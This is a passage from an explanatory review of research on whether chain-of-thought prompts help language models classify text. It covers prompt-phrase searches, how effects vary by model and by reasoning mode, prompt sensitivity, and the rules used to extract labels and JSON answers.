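The highest-scoring phrase beat "Let's think step by step" by 8.4 points, or about 110 of the 1,319 questions. The mention of a deep breath probably explains little of that gain, because "Break this down." got only about four fewer questions right. The four OPRO phrases have hardly any words in common, so no particular wording seems essential. Yang and colleagues also listed the instructions with the highest test scores out of many candidates, which probably inflates their scores a little.

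The low score for APE's phrase is more surprising, because the phrase means nearly the same as "Let's think step by step" but scored 13 points lower. One possible reason is that the PaLM 2-L model answering the questions had no training in following instructions. A model that only continues text may respond more to what usually follows a sentence than to the instruction in it.

The prompts that these searches produce contain no worked examples, but the searches themselves need questions with known answers. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a study of the limits of small models as prompt writers, followed the original procedure for 100 rounds with LLaMA-2 models and Gemini-Pro, scoring prompts in each round on 3.5% of the GSM8K training questions. Someone with that many labelled posts could instead put a few of them in the prompt.

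### A more detailed instruction written by hand

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) identifies three kinds of mistake that models still make when given "Let's think step by step": wrong calculations, missing steps and misunderstandings of the question. Its prompt instructs the model to make a plan that divides the task into smaller parts, and then to carry out the plan. A longer version, PS+, adds more detailed instructions.

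PS+ did better than earlier zero-shot prompts on ten datasets covering three types of reasoning problem, and about as well as few-shot CoT on several arithmetic datasets. This fits the 2022 study's comparison of worked examples, where the examples seemed to show the model what a complete solution looks like. A detailed instruction can partly show this without examples.

When Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution on GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from executing the plan. An instruction to plan might therefore help mainly by making the model less likely to skip a step when carrying it out. For labelling a post, it's not obvious what the plan would contain unless the guidelines list separate criteria.

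### Whether winning phrases transfer

A search finds the phrase that works best for one model on one set of questions. In *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, Hebenstreit et al. (2024) tested whether such phrases also work for other models and questions. They gave six models 198 multiple-choice questions, 33 from each of six datasets on everyday knowledge, science and medicine. They tried nine reasoning prompts and a baseline with only the question and its options.

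The scores below are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for guessing: 0 is chance level and 1 means that every answer is right.

| Model | No instruction | "Let's think step by step" | APE's phrase | Best of the nine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 (APE's phrase) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 ("Let's think step by step") |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 (spell out every detail) |
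| text-davinci-002 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 (APE's phrase) |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 (spell out every detail) |
| Command-XL | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 (rephrase the question first) |

Neither APE's phrase nor "Let's think step by step" is better in general. APE's phrase lost by 13 points on PaLM 2-L but won on four of the six models. The ranking also depended on the dataset. "Let's think step by step" averaged 0.46 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.32 for APE's phrase, but on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, APE's phrase was ahead by 0.74 to 0.61.

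With only 198 questions, many of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for a single score extends roughly 0.07 to 0.1 in each direction, so GPT-4's scores of 0.80 and 0.83 are practically the same. Comparing the prompts question by question would have been more sensitive, because every prompt was tested on the same questions.

Hebenstreit et al. conclude that gains from reasoning prompts are robust across models and datasets, but their averages over all six models support this less strongly. The average score was 0.49 without an instruction, 0.51 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.54 with the best prompt. A prompt that asked for a dialogue between a professor and a student averaged 0.47, below the no-instruction baseline. The baseline didn't tell the models to answer immediately, so GPT-4 may have reasoned on some questions anyway. If it did, its gain of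 0.09 to 0.12 understates the effect of reasoning.

They also tested placing APE's phrase before the question and after it, at the start of the answer. The position made little difference for most models, but text-davinci-002 scored 0.53 when the phrase came after the question and only 0.33, below its baseline of 0.41, when it came before.

Sprague and colleagues later found much smaller differences. They tested four common reasoning phrases, including those from Kojima's study, APE and OPRO, on seven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy hardly varied, and no phrase was consistently best. A likely reason is that Llama 3.1 already writes out steps when given a reasoning problem, so the phrase has less effect. The test covers only one model, so it is weak evidence about newer models in general.

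### Five ways to ask for clinical reasoning

None of those tests involved sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. The clinical study comes closer, although its 87 tasks also include extracting information and answering questions. After finding that CoT lowered most models' scores, Wu and colleagues checked whether their particular prompts were the cause. They wrote four more pairs of prompts, each with a direct and a CoT version, and reran the tasks on four models.

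The direct prompts all require an answer in a given format with no explanation. The CoT prompts vary more. One tells the model to reason "like a clinical expert", another asks for "step by step inductive reasoning", and another tells it to break the task into several steps as a clinician would.

CoT scored 1.2 to 3.4 points lower than direct prompting in all 20 combinations of model and prompt pair. Wu and colleagues report each loss in points and as a percentage of the direct score, which is enough to calculate approximate scores for the new prompts. The table shows these alongside the published scores for the original pair.

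| Model | Direct answering, lowest to highest | CoT, lowest to highest | Loss within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.4–40.4 | 36.8–37.7 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Mistral-Large | 41.6–42.4 | 38.8–39.4 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.5–41.6 | 37.2–40.1 | 1.5–3.3 |
| Athene-V2 | 40.8–41.7 | 37.7–40.3 | 1.2–3.1 |

For every model, the worst direct prompt beat the best CoT prompt, so no pairing of these prompts would have reversed the result. This is stronger evidence than the 20 losses alone. For Qwen2.5-72B and Athene-V2, the margin was only about half a point, so a slightly better CoT prompt could have closed it.

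The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. For Qwen2.5-72B and Athene-V2, the loss was more than twice as large with the worst pair as with the mildest. The pair that produced the largest loss for these two models produced the smallest for Mistral-Large, so a prompt that limits the loss on one model may not do so on another.

All five CoT prompts ask for general step-by-step reasoning. None tells the model to check each label's definition against the record, as a person using written guidelines might. The results therefore show that the loss doesn't depend on one particular wording, but a differently designed reasoning prompt might still help. The scores are also averages over all the tasks, so the effect on classification alone could be different.

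### Direct answers change with the wording too

Direct classification can also be extremely sensitive to wording, so a researcher cannot use just any direct prompt as the baseline. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, tested two LLaMA-2 models on seven datasets of reviews, news topics, emotions and similar material, with more than 30 prompts for each dataset. The model wrote nothing before its answer, which was the label word with the highest probability as the next token.

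The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts averaged 10 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 9 for the 70-billion-parameter one. On AG News, the larger model averaged 48% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 9 or 10 means that two prompts chosen at random will differ by 10 or 11 points on average. Most of the gains and losses from CoT in the classification tests by Guo and colleagues were far smaller, although their models were mostly much newer.

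Some of this sensitivity has nothing to do with the task, because the next token has to fit the grammar of the prompt as well as the meaning of the text. Qian and colleagues give the example of a model choosing between "tree" and "insect" for a text about neither. If the prompt ends in "It is a", the model strongly favours "tree", and if it ends in "It is an", the model favours "insect".

Their remedy is to add meaningless placeholder tokens after the prompt and read the label probabilities at a later position, where the last words of the prompt have less influence. For the smaller model, the average standard deviation fell from 10 points to 1, and average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.7%. For the larger model, the average standard deviation fell only from 9 points to 6, and the standard deviation rose on two of the seven datasets.

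The larger model's accuracy still varied with the prompt when it wrote freely and its label was taken from the text. On samples of 256 texts per dataset, average accuracy was 46.7%, and the standard deviation between prompts was about 12 points. More text before the label doesn't automatically make a classifier less sensitive to the prompt, although these prompts didn't specifically ask for reasoning.

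Newer models still have this problem when a program reads the probability of a label directly. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven models that handle both images and text, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. The models had to label images, or images with a written query, as unsafe (U) or safe (S). The score is the probability of U as a share of the two labels:

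unsafe score = P(U) / (P(U) + P(S))

They wrote 15 versions of the prompt that kept the task and the meaning of the labels the same. All 15 asked for a direct answer, though some allowed a short explanation after the label. The standard deviation of an input's unsafe score across the prompts averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. An image with an average score of 0.6 could easily score below 0.5 with some of the prompts, and a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would let it through.

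About 87% of the variation came from paraphrasing the instruction without changing the permitted output format, for example by replacing "Classify" with "Decide whether". The inputs whose scores varied most were also misclassified more often, for every model and on both datasets.

The advantage of choosing the best prompt with labelled examples mostly didn't carry over to another dataset. Weng and colleagues used one dataset to choose a single prompt and adjust its scores, then compared it with the similarly adjusted average of all 15 prompts. The single prompt gave better probabilities for all seven models on new inputs from the same dataset, but the average did better for six of the seven on the other dataset. A prompt tuned on last year's posts may therefore no longer beat the average when the posts change.

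### Comparing the two methods fairly

A fair comparison needs several wordings of both the direct and the CoT prompt. Guo and colleagues ran each of their prompts five times, which measures how much token sampling affects the score but not how much a different wording would. When CoT changes macro-F1 by a point or less, as it did in 20 of their 45 comparisons, we can't tell whether a different pair of prompts would have reversed the direction of the change.

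A comparison between CoT and direct answering should also test the same number of wordings for each. Suppose that the two methods are equally accurate on average, and that accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 9 points, as it did for the larger LLaMA-2 model. If someone tries nine CoT prompts and compares the best one with a single direct prompt, CoT will appear to be about 13 points better on average. This could have affected the survey by Sprague and colleagues. They took the best prompt for each method from every paper, which favours CoT if researchers tried more CoT prompts than direct ones.

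Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing prompts on one set of labelled texts and comparing them on another. Instead of choosing, they can also report the full range of results for each method. Five wordings of each method give 25 pairings, and a result that holds in nearly all of them is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of wording. The clinical prompts pass this test for the average over all 87 tasks, but Wu and colleagues don't report it for the classification tasks alone.

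## How the effect changes from model to model

The same instruction can greatly improve one model's score and leave another's unchanged. In 2022, the difference seemed to depend mainly on model size. Training has since become at least as important, because developers now train even small models to write out reasoning.

### Small and large models in 2022

Kojima and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" on models of very different sizes. The table shows accuracy on MultiArith for four sizes of the original GPT-3 and three of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models.

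| Model | Direct answering | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot CoT, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.3 billion parameters | 2.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.3% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| text-curie-001 | 4.3% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

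The phrase barely changed the small models' scores, which moved by only a handful of the 600 questions. Five other models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, all scored 3.2% or less with the phrase.

The jump looks sudden partly because the test included no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM family includes a model in that range. On GSM8K, the phrase raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4% for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, from 7.0% to 10.5% for the 62-billion one, and from 12.5% to 43.0% for the 540-billion one. The 62-billion model's gain is small, but it amounts to about 46 more correct answers, so the benefit did not appear all at once.

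Accuracy on these problems can also rise steeply when the model gets only gradually better at individual steps. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves about 3% of the problems. At 60% it solves 22%, and at 90% it solves 73%. A small model may therefore write out steps as instructed but gain nothing because too many of them are wrong.

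Wei and colleagues suspected that CoT helps most when the task takes several difficult steps, the model is large, and direct answers improve little as models grow. The model no longer needs to be large. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM solved 2.4% of GSM8K with zero-shot CoT, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, solved 85.4% in 2024 tests by Sprague and colleagues. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, reached 84.8% on 500 competition problems.

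Training data is a likely reason the effect differs between models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that the data for modern instruction-tuned models contains many step-by-step solutions. A small model trained on many of them can write useful steps of its own, at least for familiar kinds of problem.

### When a model writes out steps by default

Instruction tuning at first made "Let's think step by step" more effective. On MultiArith, the phrase added about 16 points for the largest GPT-3, 40 for text-davinci-001 and 61 for text-davinci-002. It beat eight worked examples on text-davinci-001, though the examples worked much better on the original GPT-3. A model that has learned to follow instructions may respond more to an instruction than to examples. Kojima and colleagues described their method as independent of instruction tuning because it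 helped models with and without such tuning.

Within a year, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* that the chain-of-thought instruction no longer helped ChatGPT with arithmetic, although it still helped with some other reasoning tasks. ChatGPT usually did best on arithmetic without the instruction, and it wrote out steps even when it wasn't told to.

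A simple formula shows why the gain disappears. Let s be the share of questions on which the model writes out steps by default. If the phrase makes it do so on every question, and the steps are equally good either way, then

gain from the phrase = (1 − s) × (accuracy with steps − accuracy without steps)

On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 37 points higher with CoT than when Sprague and colleagues made it answer immediately. If GPT-4o wrote steps by default on 90% of the questions, adding the phrase would raise its score by only 3.7 points, because the model would already be getting most of the 37-point benefit without it.

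The formula also explains why Chen found no gain on arithmetic while Sprague found very large ones. Chen compared the phrase with a prompt that gave no instruction about reasoning, while Sprague compared it with a prompt that told the model to answer at once. Classification prompts are usually closer to Sprague's baseline, because they ask only for the label. Asking for reasoning therefore still changes how an ordinary chat model labels a post, even if it makes no difference on arithmetic.

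### Worked examples and newer models

Cheng and colleagues found that newer models also gain less from worked examples on mathematics problems. Their results for weaker models suggest that size isn't the main reason. Eight examples clearly helped the older LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B but not Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer and much smaller. Size still matters among the smallest recent models, since LLaMA3.2-1B gained from examples and LLaMA3.2-3B did not.

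Cheng and colleagues tested whether the standard examples were too simple for strong models by replacing them with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Max and by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The new examples generally worked better than the standard ones, but seldom better than no examples. Changing how the examples were chosen, and how many were used, also made little difference. The few gains this produced on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three questions.

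Every prompt in the study told the model to reason step by step, so the results show that examples add little to zero-shot CoT, but not how much CoT improves on direct answering. Sprague and colleagues made that comparison with examples in the prompt. The same kinds of task gained from CoT as in their zero-shot tests, and by similar amounts. The one exception was allocating people to a team, which benefited from CoT only when the prompt included examples.

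### Do weaker models lose more?

CoT lowered most scores on clinical text, and Wu and colleagues report that weaker models lost more. They ranked 95 models by average direct-answer score, divided them into five groups of 19, and calculated each group's average loss as a percentage of the direct score. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their published results for individual models.

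| Group | Average loss, as a share of the score | Average loss in points | Change for individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 | −16.0% to −0.9% |
| Second | 6.7% | 2.6 | −16.5% to +1.7% |
| Third | 7.2% | 2.4 | −26.4% to +6.3% |
| Fourth | 8.6% | 2.4 | −26.6% to +5.4% |
| Weakest fifth | 9.9% | 1.9 | −46.9% to +9.1% |

A straight line fitted to the five percentages has an R² of 0.973, meaning that it accounts for 97.3% of the variation in them. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic link between a model's capability and the effect of CoT.

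But averaging over 19 models removes most of the differences between them before anyone fits the line. Among the individual models, the group that a model belongs to accounts for only about 3% of the variation in percentage losses, so a model's weakness is a poor predictor of how much it will lose. The averages also depend on a few extreme cases. BioMistral-7B, a medical model, lost 46.9% of its score. Without it, the weakest group's average loss would be 7.8%, less than that of the next-weakest group.

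The choice to report losses as percentages matters even more. A loss of 1.5 points is 10% of a score of 15 but only about 3% of a score of 44, so the same loss looks much worse for a weak model. When the losses are measured in points, the gradient disappears, and the weakest group lost the least.

A model's family may be a better guide to the effect of CoT than its score. Losses grew as the Llama 2 chat models got larger and stronger: the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions lost 17.1%, 22.4% and 24.4%. Seven of the 13 models that improved with CoT belong to the Qwen3 family. This suggests that training affects how a model responds to the prompt, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

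Comparing the groups is also difficult because at least nine of the 19 models in the strongest group are reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3 with their reasoning mode on. These models probably reason even without a chain-of-thought prompt.

### What direct answering means for a reasoning model

A reasoning model told to "give only the label" can still reason before answering, and the service may not show that reasoning to the user. A one-word reply therefore doesn't prove that the model answered directly. The token count is a better clue if the service reports it, as with Gemini-2.5-Flash on film reviews.

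A setting outside the prompt usually turns a model's built-in reasoning on or off. If it is on, adding a phrase like "Let's think step by step" to the prompt may make the model write out steps in addition to the reasoning it has already done.

Turning reasoning mode off doesn't always make a model answer directly. In *SyntaxBench*, the "non-thinking" setting for DeepSeek-R1-32B only stops the software from recording the reasoning separately, and the model still reasons. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 2,223 tokens on hard problems with its reasoning mode off, probably because it was working through them in the visible answer. If so, the gain from turning the mode on would be the benefit of longer, specially trained reasoning over ordinary written steps.

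### Turning built-in reasoning on and off

The *OptimalThinkingBench* study tested several models in both modes on easy questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is, and on hard puzzles and competition mathematics.

| Model | Easy questions, reasoning off | Easy, on | Hard problems, reasoning off | Hard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
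| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% |

The gains on hard problems are many times larger, but the way the researchers chose the problems exaggerates the contrast. They started with 100 types of reasoning task and four mathematics benchmarks, and kept only the 11 task types and two benchmarks on which Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on beat Qwen3-235B with reasoning off by more than ten points. The table therefore shows how much reasoning can help on problems that need it, but gives little indication of how common such problems are.

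The researchers also filtered the easy questions, keeping only those for which another model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave the expected answer in all eight attempts. Models had little room to improve on these questions, but reasoning still raised accuracy slightly, using 706 to 1,632 thinking tokens per question. A simple labelling task could have a similar result, with a small gain that may not justify the extra tokens.

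Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, compared reasoning off and on in a task closer to labelling people's views and feelings. They used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A model read the original post and one reply, then predicted, from four options, what the poster would believe, feel or intend when responding. In a separate task, the model judged which of two replies had changed the poster's mind. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of Qwen-3.5 with reasoning off, then on.

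| Task | 4 billion parameters | 35 billion | 397 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 25.3% → 25.0% | 35.8% → 41.3% | 41.0% → 48.8% |
| Belief | 66.0% → 63.5% | 71.8% → 69.8% | 80.5% → 79.0% |
| Intent | 60.8% → 60.5% | 73.8% → 66.5% | 75.0% → 74.5% |
| More persuasive reply | 64.0% → 66.5% | 75.0% → 73.0% | 76.0% → 73.0% |

Zamani and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with questions about emotion because the clues are subtle, but only complicates questions about belief, which people state more openly. The explanation for emotion fits the two larger models, which answered 22 and 31 more questions correctly out of 400 with reasoning. The smallest model performed at chance with or without reasoning, so it may have been too weak to benefit, like the small models of 2022.

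The evidence for the second half is weaker. The losses on belief were 6 to 10 questions out of 400, and the changes on persuasive replies were 4 to 6 out of 200. The largest loss in the table, 29 questions, was on intent, and only for the middle model. The answers on emotion are also less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them after reading the poster's actual response. When three people tried to pick the right options from the same material, they agreed least often on emotion.

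Reasoning can also lower accuracy on a task with two fixed labels, such as the palindrome test in *SyntaxBench*. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on, a difference of about 53 of the 800 strings.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* compared separate instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on LogiQA2. The instruction-tuned models scored 58.4% and the reasoning models 54.1%, but their training differed in more than whether they reasoned before answering. The instruction-tuned models also wrote out reasoning whenever the benchmark supplied a CoT prompt. GPT-4o checked the responses and judged that the instruction-tuned models skipped necessary steps in 34.2% of cases, compared with 20.3% for the reasoning models. Skipping steps may work when a model can recognise the form of an argument immediately,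 but this comparison can't show that turning reasoning off would produce the same gain.

### Adding the phrase to a model that already reasons

In the clinical study, Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in both modes, each with a direct prompt and a CoT prompt, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the switch from that of the prompt. The table shows the change in the average score over all 87 tasks, in points, calculated from their published results.

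| Model | Turning reasoning on, direct prompt | Adding the CoT prompt, reasoning off | Adding the CoT prompt, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +5.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +6.1 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +3.4 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +4.7 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.7 | −6.5 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +2.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Turning reasoning on raised the score of every model. The chain-of-thought prompt raised the score in three of four comparisons for the two smallest Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. For the other models, it lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, including all six with reasoning on.

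The prompt asked for a detailed analysis before the result. A model with its reasoning mode on had presumably already analysed the record, so it had to write a second analysis for the reader. That gives it another chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one or to end in the wrong format. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* raises another possibility, that outside guidance conflicts with how a reasoning model has learned to work through problems.

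Instructions about how to reason can still matter. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking with each of two prompts and with neither. The first prompt told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, choose the right framework for the problem and notice missing information. The second told it to express doubt at every step.

| Questions | No added prompt | Match confidence to reasoning | Doubt every step |
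|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 84.8% | 90.6% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 58.4% | 62.0% | 46.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 49.1% | 49.8% | 45.6% |

The differences on GPQA could be due to chance, but those on the two sets of mathematics problems were statistically significant. The model reasons in all three conditions, so the prompts must have affected the quality of its reasoning. Each prompt changes several things at once, so it is hard to know which part helped or hurt. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a reasoning model ignores such instructions. A labelling prompt that tells the model to question every judgement might make its labels noticeably worse.

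### What OpenAI advises

OpenAI has advised against the phrase "think step by step" since its first reasoning models. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI told users in the o1 documentation to keep prompts simple and avoid chain-of-thought prompts because the model already reasons internally. It also warned that some familiar prompting techniques could make results worse. The Decoder reported similar advice for the whole o-series, including a specific instruction to avoid the phrase.

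OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, likewise recommends prompting reasoning models differently from ordinary GPT models. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* advises giving the GPT models more explicit instructions. This advice fits the results of *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton (2025), in which reasoning models gained only marginally from a CoT prompt and took 20% to 80% longer.

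For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells users to describe the result they want, the criteria for success, the rules about evidence and the output format. It advises against step-by-step process guidance unless the exact path matters, which goes further than the earlier warning about a single phrase. A classification prompt that followed this advice would define each label, state what counts as evidence, and set an order of checks only where the labelling guidelines require one.

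## How the answer is requested and read

A classification study needs one label per text, but a chain of thought may name several labels, none, or one that isn't on the list. Researchers therefore need a rule for turning it into a label. Direct answers need a rule too, but it can be simple when the whole reply is "benign". The choice of rule, or the wording of the request for an answer, can create a large gain from CoT or remove one.

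### Finding one label in a paragraph

Suppose a model has to label a post as hateful or benign, and the correct label is benign. The model writes, "This looks hateful at first because it contains a slur. But the writer is quoting the insult to condemn it, so the post is benign." A program that takes the first label it finds records "hateful" and marks the reply wrong, while one that takes the last label records "benign" and marks it right.

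Taking the last label isn't always safer than taking the first. If the model writes "The post is benign. Without the final sentence, it would have been hateful", its answer is the first label, "benign".

Such errors don't cancel out if models tend to mention one label before rejecting it. For example, a model might reach the right conclusion on all of 100 posts, 10 of them hateful. If its reasoning mentions "hateful" first on 9 of the 90 benign posts, the first-label rule marks 19 posts as hateful instead of 10, and the F1 score for "hateful" falls from 1 to 0.69.

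A program that looks for the word "hateful" will also find it in "not hateful". If the model concludes that the post is "borderline" or "offensive", there is no valid label, and the researcher has to decide whether to count the reply as wrong, drop it or ask again. A common remedy is to tell the model to finish with a line such as "Label: benign" and to read only that line, which works as long as the model writes it.

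### Two yes-or-no tasks from 2022

The second prompt in the 2022 method was another remedy, because it asked for the answer separately after the reasoning. For yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues normally used the answer phrase "The answer (Yes or No) is", adding "Therefore" in front when it followed a chain of thought. The program removed punctuation and took the first word that was exactly "yes" or "no". Kojima and colleagues also repeated the tests on 11 of the 12 datasets with the plainer phrase "The answer is". The table shows accuracy for direct answering, accuracy for zero-shot CoT and the change in points.

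| Dataset | Phrase that names the answer format | Change | Plain phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7% → 54.8% | +42.1 | 54.3% → 52.3% | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8% → 91.4% | +78.6 | 53.8% → 87.8% | +34.0 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3% → 67.5% | +18.2 | 33.6% → 61.8% | +28.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% → 64.6% | −4.2 | 72.6% → 64.0% | −8.6 |
| MultiArith | 17.7% → 78.7% | +61.0 | 22.7% → 79.3% | +56.6 |

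On StrategyQA, changing the answer phrase turns one of the largest gains in the study into a small loss. The 12.7% score for direct prompting is suspicious because guessing would get about half of the questions right. If every reply had contained a "yes" or a "no", reversing them all would have scored 87.3%, which is hardly plausible for a model that otherwise scored about 54%. Most of the direct replies probably contained neither word. "Probably not", for example, would be counted as unanswered. If the replies that did contain "yes" or "no" were right as often as they were with the plain phrase, they made up only about a quarter of the total.

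Kojima and colleagues printed both sets of results and did not claim a gain on StrategyQA, writing that zero-shot CoT brought no improvement on commonsense tasks. But a reader who looked only at the results for the default phrase would see a gain of 42 points. Most of the newer models that Sprague and colleagues tested do benefit on these questions, so the 2022 result may partly reflect the limits of text-davinci-002.

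Coin Flip has the same answer format and the same low baseline, but zero-shot CoT still produces a real gain. In each question, a coin starts heads up, four people in turn either flip it or don't, and the task is to determine whether it is still heads up. With the plain phrase, direct answering scored 53.8%, which on 500 questions is hard to distinguish from guessing. Zero-shot CoT got 170 more questions right. As in the puzzles about swapped objects, each step depends on the one before.

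The answer phrase affected direct answers more than answers after reasoning on 8 of the 11 datasets. In a chain of thought, the model has often stated its conclusion before it reaches the phrase, so the phrase may have less influence on the answer. A poorly chosen phrase can therefore make CoT look better than it is by worsening the direct answers used as the baseline.

For multiple-choice questions, the program took the first capital letter from A to E anywhere in the answer text. This rule also explains why Kojima and colleagues counted some replies that chose several options, such as "B, C, and D", as correct. A program that took the last letter or accepted only a single choice would have marked that reply wrong. The same rule would have read "Certainly D" as C. For prompts with worked examples, the program looked for "The answer is" and, if the phrase was missing, searched backwards from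 the end of the reply. In the comparison, zero-shot and few-shot CoT therefore differed in reading rule as well as prompt.

### Answers in a required format

Many developers avoid parsing free text by requiring a structured format such as JSON, in which every value has a name. A reply might have a "reasoning" field that contains the chain of thought and a "label" field that contains only "benign". A schema lists the fields and what each may contain.

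The prompt can ask for the format, or software can enforce it through constrained decoding. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. If "hateful" has a probability of 30%, "benign" 20% and all other tokens 50%, permitting only the two labels raises their probabilities to 60% and 40%. The model can no longer answer "borderline", but the label it gives may still be wrong.

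Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested whether such formats lower accuracy. They used five models, three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, and averaged the results over nine variations of the prompt. On the reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally led to lower scores. For GSM8K, they also compared asking for JSON in general with asking for particular fields:

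| Model | Free text | JSON, no fields specified | JSON with specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Asking for JSON without specifying the fields made little difference to three of the four models. Specifying the fields caused most of the drop in performance, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the prompt's wording. For Claude 3 Haiku, the standard deviation across prompts was 22.9 points.

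Tam and colleagues concluded that unreadable replies were not the main cause of the losses. On last letters, for example, only 0.15% of Llama 3 8B's JSON replies were unreadable, but it scored 38 points lower than with free text. That conclusion doesn't fit Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K, where 60% of the JSON replies were unreadable. If those replies would otherwise have been right as often as the free-text ones, they could account for about 52 of the 63 points it lost. Asking Claude 3 Haiku to repair the unreadable replies raised the scores.

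On the classification tasks, however, JSON mode (a setting that makes the model produce valid JSON) did about as well as free text and sometimes better. The tasks were choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, sorting financial texts into five categories, judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, and identifying stereotypes. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly on the diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by narrowing the possible answers, while free text leaves more room for distractions and parsing errors.

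Structured formats such as JSON and YAML can also produce unreadable labels when nothing forces the model to follow them. When the prompt asked for YAML, 87% of Claude 3 Haiku's diagnoses were unreadable, compared with 0.1% for JSON. On the stereotype task, 10% of the same model's labels were unreadable with JSON and 0.1% with YAML. A format that works for one model and dataset therefore needs checking again when either changes.

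### Label first or reasoning first

Tam and colleagues also found that in JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply on the last letters task put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the model gave a direct answer followed by an explanation.

With x for the prompt, z for the reasoning and y for the label, the probability of the whole reply depends on the order as follows:

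Label first: P(y | x) × P(z | x, y)

Reasoning first: P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

If the label y comes first, the model generates the reasoning z too late to affect it. Adding a reasoning field can still change the label slightly, as any rewording of the prompt can. A reasoning model is a partial exception because it also reasons before the visible reply, and that reasoning can affect the label.

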